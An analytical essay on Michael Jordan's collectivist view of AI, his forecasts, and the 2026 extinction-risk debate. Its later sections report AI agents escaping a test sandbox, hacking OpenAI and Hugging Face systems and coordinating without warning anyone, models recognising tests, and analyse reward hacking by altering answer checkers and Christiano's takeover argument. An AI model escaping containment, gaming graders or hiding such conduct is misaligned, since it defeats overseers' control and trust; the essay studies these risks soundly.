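Jordan set out his position most fully in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, which he posted in July 2025 and revised in November. Its central idea, the collectivist view, is that intelligence is largely social and that engineers should design AI systems as parts of groups and markets. He discussed it that August in Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), where he said that he would not do very well alone on a desert island, and that even in a foreign country he would struggle without his decades of education and other people to ask.

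Jordan describes LLMs as collectives because their knowledge comes from an enormous number of people. He writes that where many of those people agreed, training can turn the agreement into useful abstractions. He considers an LLM as much like a culture as like a person, since cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions. He adds that "cultures have personalities", which would explain why a chatbot seems to have one.

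Search engines copied websites' pages for their indexes and sent the sites visitors in return. Jordan argues that this bargain fails when a model answers the question itself instead of sending the user to a website. Suppose a recipe site gets 100,000 visitors a month from searches and earns $10 for every thousand. If an LLM answers 70 percent of those searches, the site's monthly income from them falls from $1,000 to $300, although its recipes are as useful as ever. If the owner then stops testing recipes, future models will have less to learn from. This is a strong argument for paying contributors, and it holds whether the LLM is a culture, a person or a machine of some other kind.

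Jordan argues from information asymmetry against the idea of a superintelligence that knows everything and tells people the answers. In the Thriving on Overload interview he gave the example of a worker who knows how good they are and may pretend to be better or worse. No amount of computing gives an employer direct access to that knowledge. An airline faces a similar problem with its passengers, so it lets them choose between business and economy class. Jordan concluded that an all-knowing adviser is impossible, because people will keep things to themselves and sometimes lie.

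Jordan is right about omniscience, but a machine can be dangerous without it. A good poker player wins without seeing the other players' cards. Machines could also offer people menus of options, as airlines do, and learn from their choices. In the argument for extinction risk, the machine is often the better-informed party. Its developers want to know what it will work towards when nobody is checking, and they can't simply ask it, for the same reason that an employer can't simply ask a worker about their abilities. Jordan's field therefore describes the alignment problem well.

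### Three ways of thinking and no equations

In Jordan's view, designing such systems requires three ways of thinking together. Consider a database of hospital patients:

- *Computational thinking* deals with storing the records, answering queries quickly and protecting privacy.
- *Inferential thinking* asks what the records imply about new patients, and how uncertain the answer is. The original patients may all be dead, but their data can still help someone else.
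- *Economic thinking* asks why people supplied these records. A clinic that gains from a favourable result may send only its successes.

Existing subjects combine two of the three. Machine learning joins computation and inference, econometrics joins inference and economics, and algorithmic game theory joins economics and computation. Jordan wants universities to teach all three together. In 2015 he and colleagues at Berkeley designed Data 8, a first-year course that combined computation and inference. Students learn to test a treatment by pooling the results of treated and untreated people, shuffling them many times, and seeing how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. More than 1,500 students now take the course each semester. Jordan would like to add economic topics such as auctions and contracts.

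Even this combination would lack a foundation that older engineering fields had. Jordan writes that electrical engineers could rely on Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, and chemical engineers on Schrödinger's equation, which describes the behaviour of particles such as electrons. These equations helped engineers find simpler approximations and build systems from separate parts, so they could trace a failure to its source. AI has no equivalent, and he concludes, "We are winging it."

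But MIT began teaching chemical engineering in 1888, 38 years before Erwin Schrödinger published his equation, so engineers can develop good design principles before they have the underlying equations. This is encouraging for Jordan's programme, though dangerous abilities will be harder to foresee until AI has such principles.

### Thirty mice and thirty pieces of food

Jordan illustrates the difference between individual and collective intelligence with a psychology experiment. Mice that learn that the left branch of a maze has twice as much food as the right tend to go left about two-thirds of the time, a habit called probability matching. This is a mistake for a lone mouse, which would find food more often by always going left. If the food is on the left in two trials out of three, a mouse that always goes left finds it 67 percent of the time, while one that matches finds it only 56 percent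 of the time.

The habit makes more sense in a group. Suppose there are 30 mice, 20 pieces of food on the left and 10 on the right, and each mouse needs one piece. If all the mice go left, 10 go hungry and the 10 pieces on the right go to waste. If 20 go left and 10 go right, every mouse eats.

Each of Jordan's mice chooses at random, independently of the others, so the number that go left varies around 20. If 23 go left, three of them find nothing and three pieces remain on the right. On average, about two pieces go to waste.

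| How the mice choose | Average number of pieces eaten |
|---|---|
| All go left | 20 |
| Each goes left with a probability of two-thirds, independently | about 28 |
| A planner sends 20 left and 10 right | 30 |
| One random draw, with the same odds, decides for all of them | about 17 |

In the podcast Jordan told the story with ducks on a lake and said that the random rule gets the most food eaten. The rule falls slightly short of the maximum, but it needs no communication or central authority. Jordan said a planner who tells everyone where to go is like the Soviet Union. With 30 mice and a known amount of food, the planner does best. The comparison is fairer when food is scattered over a large area, the amounts keep changing and nobody can see all the food.

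The example does not show that a group can solve a problem that a clever individual could not. If a mouse knew that the other 29 were going left, it would go right, where it would be sure of a piece instead of having two chances in three. It could reason this way about the others without any concern for the group's welfare, and so could a highly capable machine.

The table's last row shows a risk of building a collective out of AI agents. Random choice helps the mice only because they choose independently. Thirty agents running copies of the same LLM may respond alike to the same information, and could then do worse than 30 mice that always go left.

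### Whether a collective can act as one agent

Four months before Jordan's paper, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist made a similar argument in *Science*, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The sociologist, James Evans, had also worked with Jordan on "How AI Fails Us". The four researchers compare LLMs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up a lot of information about supply and demand while leaving most of it out, and they think an LLM does something similar for written culture. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine.

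Farrell and colleagues go further than Jordan, who says only that comparing an LLM to a culture is as valid as comparing it to a person. They say that LLMs are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling will not change this, because the models sample text without any idea of truth, while people and animals act on the world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. But Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same one day, and they treat how to handle such systems as a separate question.

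Both papers are persuasive about where an LLM's knowledge comes from, but it does not follow that something made from many people's words cannot act as one agent. Jordan's account of human intelligence counts against that conclusion. If a person's abilities come mostly from their culture, as he says, then people are also made from the contributions of others, and they still make plans and carry them out. A company is also a collective, and it can pursue a takeover for years while its staff come and go.

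The comparison with a culture is apt for a model trained only to predict text, which can continue a speech by a bishop or a pirate. Developers then use people's ratings to train the model to respond as one consistent assistant. When they connect that assistant to a browser and give it a task, it can take many steps towards a single outcome, regardless of how many people wrote the text it was trained on.

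Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method AlphaGo used, takes the model further from its sources. HEC Paris noted that when LeCun urged the Paris conference to abandon this method, it was already at the core of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported that an experimental version of R1, trained this way without worked solutions from people, raised its score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

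Small improvements can add up to a new ability, even if each step only brings out what the model had already learned from human text, as a sceptic could argue. LeCun had warned in Paris that errors in LLMs' predictions can grow exponentially. If a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task about once in 200 attempts. If training raises the figure to 99 percent, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

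Reinforcement learning also changes what the model is trained to do, from predicting what people would write to getting a high score. If the score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted, the result is the kind of failure that Jordan and his co-authors described in 2021 using Goodhart's law.

A culture is not necessarily safer than an agent. Farrell and colleagues point out that print helped bring about the French Revolution, and that central banks reduced the economy to a few key numbers and paid little attention to the housing market before the crash of 2008. Nobody had to intend the crash, and if LLMs become as important as markets or bureaucracies, people could lose control of events in the same way, without any machine that resembles a person.

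## How Jordan's forecasts have fared

Jordan seldom put dates on his predictions, and some of his best-known statements describe the present more than the future. Nine of his predictions are definite enough to check against events up to December 2026.

| Year | Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A "big-data winter" will come within two to five years | Wrong |
| 2014 | Capabilities will build up slowly, with no single moment of arrival | Mixed: right about the moment, wrong about the speed |
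| 2014 | A program passing the Turing test will be an unimportant media event | Right |
| 2018 | Most people will own a household robot in ten years | Not yet due |
| 2018 | Nobody will make machines smarter than people "in our lifetime" | Not yet due, but much too confident |
| 2018 | Computers will not match human abstract reasoning "for the foreseeable future" | Mostly wrong |
| 2018 | Meaning, causality, uncertainty and long-term goals are unsolved problems | Right then, much less so now |
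| 2018 | Road transport will come to resemble air-traffic control | Wrong so far, but he set no date |
| 2025 | LLMs lack sound error bars | Mixed |

### The winter that didn't come

Jordan gave Gomes a "two- to five-year span" for the start of the big-data winter, which meant between October 2016 and October 2019. In the middle of that period, he said that "every big business in the world" was using machine learning on some level. In March 2019, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning.

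The phrase "big data" did go out of fashion, but investors moved their money to AI. By August 2026 Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, had quarterly revenue above $96 billion, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a log of news relevant to public predictions about AI. Investors may still lose confidence, but a crash now would come at least seven years too late to fit Jordan's forecast.

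### Household robots and the gretch

"In ten years, I expect most people to own a household robot", Jordan said in a lecture reported in *Mike Jordan on machine learning*, an article in the British mathematics magazine Chalkdust. He thought it would be like having a mobile phone that moved around. The article is undated, but it appeared in the magazine's seventh issue, published on 12 March 2018, so the ten years end in early 2028. The forecast will probably fail, since most people still don't own even a robot vacuum cleaner, the most common household robot.

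Jordan was far more cautious about intelligence. He said anyone who predicted machines smarter than people didn't know what they were talking about: "Not in our lifetime, not for a long time." He used a made-up word, "gretch," to show what machines lacked. A person who hears that "the gretch walked from London to Cambridge in an hour" learns a lot about gretches, including that they have something like legs and can cover about 50 miles in an hour. Adding the word to an ML system's training data would barely change what the system knew.

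Jordan was right about training, where one sentence among billions barely changes the weights. But LLMs turned out to be able to draw the same conclusions as a person from a sentence in their input, without any change to their weights. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, and it used the words sensibly in new sentences.

Jordan expected a robot in most homes by 2028 and thought real understanding of language was remote. Instead, machines that could hold a conversation came first, within five years of the lecture, and household robots are still rare.

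### Gradual progress and the Turing test

In 2014 Jordan expected "a slow accumulation of capabilities" and thought there would probably be no single moment when people would want to announce a new intelligent entity. People have since made such announcements but have not agreed on them. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man gave a definition or a test, and researchers have no generally accepted one. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, responded with a list of ten tasks, at least eight of which a machine would have to complete to count as AGI.

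Jordan's prediction that the change would be slow has fared worse, as ChatGPT appeared eight years after he made it. He described the change in terms of generations, with children taking for granted what had surprised their parents. At some point, he said, people would find they could talk naturally with the devices around them and would remember how different things were when they were young.

Progress has since become faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours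 in November 2026.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even the lowest figure is far above the horizons of models twenty months earlier.

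AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

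Jordan was right that a program passing the Turing test would be a minor media event. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had questioners text a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the questioners chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time. The result made headlines for a few days, and hardly anybody treated it as the arrival of a new kind of mind. Eighteen months later, AGI Society listed the test in one row of a long table of proposed tests of general intelligence.

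### Abstract reasoning about real situations

In 2018, Jordan said that computers would not match people at abstract reasoning about real situations "for the foreseeable future", but he gave no deadline. If he meant only that nobody in 2018 could foresee such machines, he was not predicting when they would arrive. Most readers probably took him to mean that the machines were decades away.

Mathematics is the clearest case of abstract reasoning, and one example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. In September 2026 OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem from an unreleased model. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and like the Riemann hypothesis it carries a million-dollar prize. According to AGI Society, OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the proof.

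Someone defending Jordan could answer that mathematics isn't a real situation. Forecasting is. Metaculus, a website where people and programs predict events, asks such things as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. A forecaster has to decide which facts matter, imagine what could go wrong and put a probability on the outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots:

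| Period | Bots' average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time, so that result is a tie. The best people still have an edge as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best.

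AI models perform worse when nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

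The long tasks also leave out part of ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who knew the project would be faster. Jordan's statement therefore remains partly true for open-ended judgement, but it stopped being true after about eight years for problems with checkable answers.

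### Four problems from 2018

In the same essay, Jordan correctly identified four problems as open in 2018: bringing meaning and reasoning into language systems, inferring causes, representing uncertainty in a form computers can handle, and building systems that set and pursue long-term goals. But he thought the fashion for collecting data and training deep networks was drawing attention away from these problems, and most of the progress on them has since come from that work.

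Language is the clearest example. In 2014 Jordan gave "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" as an example of a hard question. Search engines handled the word "not" badly. He expected progress to come one subject at a time, and his own group had worked on questions about geography. Developers instead trained LLMs on text about all kinds of subjects at once, and the models came to handle such sentences routinely. A model may still name the wrong city, but usually for some reason other than missing the "not".

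The evidence on cause and effect is narrower. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. To do well, a program has to run simple experiments to learn what its actions cause, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. These environments are small, though, and a player can repeat an action to see what it does. However capable a system is, it can't determine from a hospital's records whether a treatment works without further assumptions or a trial.

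Agents now pursue goals through tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so the claim that such systems don't exist is out of date. They are worse at the other half of Jordan's phrase, deciding which goals are worth pursuing, and METR's failed test designs are one example. A day is also short compared with the years people spend on a career or a research programme.

### Error bars

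The remaining problem is uncertainty, the one Jordan knows best, and in 2025 he was still complaining that LLMs lacked sound error bars. The first test of a stated probability is calibration, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence in multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before the training that turned it into an assistant, but that the match was noticeably worse afterwards.

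Forecasting contests test whether models can do better when someone keeps score. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent earns 0.25. Suppose that a forecaster faces events that each have an 80 percent chance. Saying 80 percent gives an average score of

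0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16,

while saying 99 percent gives about 0.20. Overconfidence therefore costs points even when the forecaster is right about which outcome is likelier.

In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, had a better score than GPT-4.5 on the ForecastBench benchmark, 0.081 against 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up by July 2026.

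Some of that skill may come from copying market prices. Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many traders. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. A program could do very well on those questions by repeating the price.

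These results show that LLMs can produce good probabilities when engineers build a system for that purpose and can use outcomes to correct it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a contract usually gets an answer with no probability attached, and nobody records whether it was right. Even if the model had a good average score, that person couldn't tell from it how far to trust a particular answer. Jordan's complaint is still fair about most everyday use, but it is no longer true that the models can't judge uncertainty well.

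### Driverless cars without a control tower

Jordan's model for future roads is air-traffic control, in which a controller on the ground gives each plane a route and a height and keeps it away from the others. The driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, instead plan their own paths. Each car uses its own cameras, radar and lasers to find its place on a detailed map and predict what nearby road users will do. Staff can provide guidance remotely when a car's software requests it, but nobody assigns the car a place in the traffic, and most of the vehicles around it have human drivers who share no data with it.

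Driverless cars have worked better than Jordan's essay would lead a reader to expect. Waymo's 2025 comparison with human drivers, which AGI Society cites, covers 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 percent rarer than for people driving in the same areas. A central controller ought to help most at intersections, so much of the safety gain evidently comes from better individual driving.

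Jordan's concern about how the parts fit together also has some support. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This was a precaution for each car, but so many cars sent requests at once that they stood waiting and blocked streets, which made the traffic worse.

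### What the misses damage

Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

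People who follow AI for a living have had to revise their views quickly. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher made forecasts for the year, and a month later found the ones about software much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a judgement from the year before that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters.

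Some well-known predictions failed in the opposite direction. In 2019 Brooks quoted Elon Musk's promise that a million Teslas on the road the next year would need no attention from anyone inside. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. AI Forecast Ledger links to a 2026 report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them.

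Jordan's errors were ordinary, but he made them with unusual confidence. He wanted error bars on every prediction but gave none for his own, "not in our lifetime". A 2018 forecast of a one in five chance of such machines within 15 years would be much easier to defend now.

Jordan's failed forecasts mainly damage his claim that general intelligence is far off. They also weaken any argument that depends on that claim, including his reason in the 2018 essay for leaving a general problem-solver out of his plans. His claim that the danger isn't credible can no longer rest on general intelligence being far off and needs other support.

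Jordan's case for a new kind of engineering never depended on slow progress. Hinton's forecast went wrong partly because radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals have to fit the software into the rest of their work. According to the same log, Meta planned to reorganise around AI agents and cut some teams by 60 percent, but abandoned the plan after agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". Such failures do more damage when agents are more capable. More capable agents might eventually learn to prevent these failures too, but when METR asked models to design tests of AI systems, a basic part of the engineering Jordan wants, the models produced nothing its staff could use.

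## The dispute over superintelligence and extinction in 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 turned extinction by AI from a specialist worry into front-page news. AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, and a young researcher resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone.

In July OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased research model, could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the isolation and broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had not intended this and described it as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. METR's *Brief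 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Parekh (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report in the newsletter *AI*, writes that Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

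Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That month he also called for AI development to slow down, and Axios later reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him.

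Jordan told Cerf that he had found the summer "totally frustrating". He had already set out most of his case in May, in his interview with Machine Learning Street Talk. In October he lectured at the London School of Economics under the title of his 2025 position paper, and in November he returned to parts of his case on Schrepel's podcast.

### A term from science fiction

Jordan thinks the trouble began with the term "AI". He told Cerf that it was bound to produce hysteria, and that when it stopped being exciting enough, people moved on to "AGI" and then "superintelligence". In May he had called AGI "a PR term" that distorts research and confuses young people.

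Dramatic language can hide what happened. Cameron (2026) wrote in the *Scientific American* article *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok". OpenAI's less dramatic explanation, that the models were trying to solve a test, is more useful because it suggests what to fix.

But a term's origin, even in fiction, is poor evidence about whether the thing it names can exist. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a novel published in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. This doesn't make superintelligence any more likely. The worry about the Hugging Face incident also doesn't depend on the word "superintelligence". Software got past the controls meant to contain it because doing so helped with its task.

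In November Jordan returned to his objection that no machine can know everything. According to Schrepel, he thinks it makes little sense to imagine one model "sitting on a hill knowing everything", because much knowledge stays local. That is not very reassuring about security, because knowledge stays local only if its owners protect it well enough, which becomes harder as machines get better at searching. The agents in July found a previously unknown software flaw and used login details that other organisations had accidentally left public.

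### Copies that share what they learn

As Jordan summarised it for Cerf, Hinton's argument is that scientists have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, that they can then make as many copies as they like, and that combining what the copies learn will lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan said that "none of the steps in this argument is credible".

Hinton's own version starts from a difference between computers and brains. After leaving Google in May 2023, he told the BBC that researchers were developing a kind of intelligence "very different from the intelligence we have". All copies of a digital model have the same weights, so they can learn separately and "share their knowledge instantly". He compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. No two brains are wired alike, so people have to pass on knowledge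 slowly, through language.

He also told *MIT Technology Review* that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the LLMs of the time had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained far more factual knowledge than any one person. He suggested that the models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. That possibility worried him whether or not the models worked the way brains do.

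The sharing works by simple arithmetic. Suppose that *K* copies of a model each read different documents, and copy *k* works out that a particular weight should change by *d*ₖ. Every copy then makes the average change:

new weight = old weight + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_K) / *K*.

If the weight is 1.0, and one copy's documents would raise it by 0.4 while another's would lower it by 0.2, both copies average the changes and move to 1.1. Each copy has then learned from documents it never processed. Copies of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights can exchange 16 trillion bits in one such step, whereas a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred.

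Jordan's objection looks different when applied to each step:

- *Understanding the brain.* Jordan is right that scientists don't understand it, and he said in May that neuroscientists would deny that LLMs have much to do with it. But Hinton's argument doesn't require this step. In 2014 he gave only "a small chance" to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation through several layers.
- *Copying.* This is an ordinary fact about software.
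- *Pooling what the copies learn.* Developers do this whenever they train an LLM on many chips at once. It is less true after release. Copies of a chatbot talk to millions of people, but their weights normally stay fixed until the company collects new data and trains the model again.
- *Runaway growth.* This step is much more doubtful. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that ten times as much text reduced a model's prediction error by only about 20 percent, and a thousand times as much would reduce it by about half. Copies that pool their experience therefore run into diminishing returns, unless they also find better ways to learn.
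- *Taking control.* Hinton has argued that a system able to set its own subgoals will tend to seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. Jordan's summary leaves this step out.

In May, Jordan said that talk of recursive self-improvement in AI "feels like a metaphor", since researchers already work with algorithms that improve and he did not see them getting out of control like a virus. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that some self-improvement is already under way, with people still in charge of it, but nobody knows whether it will fade or accelerate.

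Two of the five steps are therefore routine engineering, one is not part of Hinton's argument, and two are uncertain. Jordan could still be right about the conclusion, because the argument fails if any step is wrong. His case would be stronger if he focused on runaway growth and explained why he expects it to stop before it becomes dangerous.

He also conceded to Machine Learning Street Talk that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce errors, works at massive scale "more than we would've ever imagined". This weakens his objection about the brain, though he doesn't think gradient descent shows how the brain works.

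### Training that rewards high scores

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His argument doesn't depend on claims about brains or on copies of a model pooling what they learn.

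The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose that a model can either work on a task honestly or cheat, for instance by altering the program that checks its answer. A cheat that the grader doesn't notice passes 90 percent of the time, and one that it notices always fails. Training strengthens whatever earns the higher average score. It will therefore favour cheating unless the grader catches enough of it:

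| Chance that honest work passes | Share of cheats the grader must catch |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 60 percent | 33 percent |
| 20 percent | 78 percent |
| 1 percent | 99 percent |

This only requires the training algorithm to reinforce the behaviour that came before a high score. The model doesn't have to calculate any of it or want anything.

Jordan should find this argument familiar. A model learns to cheat when its chance of fooling the grader is high enough, just as a company runs a trial of a useless drug when its chance of fooling the regulator is high enough. His field also suggests a remedy, which is to penalize the cheats that the grader notices. If the model loses a full point for each of these instead of earning nothing, the grader has to catch only 37 percent of cheats on the task where honest work passes 20 percent of the time. But the penalty also rewards models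 for cheating in ways that are harder to spot, because it applies only to cheats that the grader notices.

Cheating on tests is far from taking over, but Christiano described one way the first could lead to the second in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training may select for systems that seek influence, because influence helps them do well by almost any measure, and such systems could behave well until people can no longer correct them. A model might instead learn a collection of narrow tricks that never add up to a plan. Testing which has happened is difficult, because the model would look the same in both cases for as long as people could easily stop it. The timing of three years is Christiano's own judgement, and people can reject it but still accept that he has identified a real fault in training.

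Jordan's objections to Hinton don't apply to this version. It starts from Goodhart's law, which "How AI Fails Us", a 2021 paper Jordan co-wrote, used to criticise autonomous machines.

### Bad engineering and loss of control

When Cerf asked whether the Hugging Face hack was "fear marketing" or a sign of new problems with the models, Jordan said it was both, but above all bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong. He thought OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do anything and encouraged them, and that people who fear extinction were then delighted to claim that the agents were self-aware and trying to destroy humanity.

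His comparison is not quite right, because engineers do cause explosions on purpose. From 1911 the US Bureau of Mines set off coal-dust explosions in an experimental mine in Pennsylvania to learn how to prevent them. In 1954 American engineers deliberately destroyed a small nuclear reactor in the Idaho desert, and the blast was larger than they had predicted. It was reasonable for OpenAI to test a dangerous ability, but the test went wrong because it did not stay inside the environment OpenAI had built for it.

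OpenAI's report supports much of the rest of Jordan's criticism. Agents had already used the same piece of internal software to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. A chemical plant would be expected to stop and investigate after two such warnings before its next run. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards it already uses in its products, but wasn't using in the test, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But it had tried to isolate the agents, so Jordan was wrong to suggest that it simply let them do as they liked.

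However, bad engineering may be how loss of control happens. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists gaps in the company's safeguards alongside misalignment in training, and includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. Better containment would have kept these agents in, but its absence doesn't explain why they were trying to get out.

In May Jordan had described how he would make such systems safe. He called "AI safety" a buzzword and said it isn't bad to build systems nobody fully understands, as long as engineers put the right things around them. His example was a bank that refuses someone a loan based on a neural network's output. Showing the applicant a circuit inside the network would be useless. A second program could instead find 50 similar applicants and show how those who got the loan differed from those who didn't, so the applicant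 would know what to change.

His other example was the autopilot. Airliners crash far less often than when he was a child, which he credits to autopilots that fly most of the time and human pilots who step in when necessary. Machine Learning Street Talk titled this part of the conversation "Safety is a property of the whole system". The host objected that flying between two places is a well-specified problem. Jordan partly agreed, but pointed out that weather changes and people do stupid things.

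A more important difference is that an autopilot, unlike the July agents, doesn't look for ways around the pilot. Suppose a sandbox has three independent barriers, and each fails once in a hundred attempts. An accident would get through all three once in a million attempts. But if 1,200 agents each make a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70 percent. Persistence can defeat a design that would be very safe against accidents, and OpenAI warns in its report that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment.

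Jordan's approach also relies on systems behaving predictably. The host raised the philosopher's example of a hen that expects to be fed every morning, because it always has been, until the farmer wrings its neck. Jordan would answer by collecting fresh data about the cases that matter, as he does with AlphaFold. This works if the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is collecting data. In *Scoop*, Coxon told Mills (2026) that models recognise tests and think about being tested, and that this had become "just a daily fact" of working with them.

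The incident fits Jordan's view of intelligence better than he acknowledged, because no single machine acted alone. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer that uses METR's data, covers 1,206 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack. At least 20 asked themselves in writing whether they should take part in it or in other cheating, and three considered warning a human, but METR found none that tried. If each agent had even a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,206 would stay silent would be about 1 in 180,000.

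People who design institutions often rely on somebody inside to object. A human conspiracy of 700 would be very hard to keep secret, because its members would have different loyalties and fears. Agents that run on the same one or two models don't have that variety. Jordan's work on collectives is therefore relevant to preventing such incidents. A designer could mix different models, reward agents for reporting problems and give them an easy way to do it. But the need for such precautions is hard to reconcile with his confidence that the danger is science fiction.

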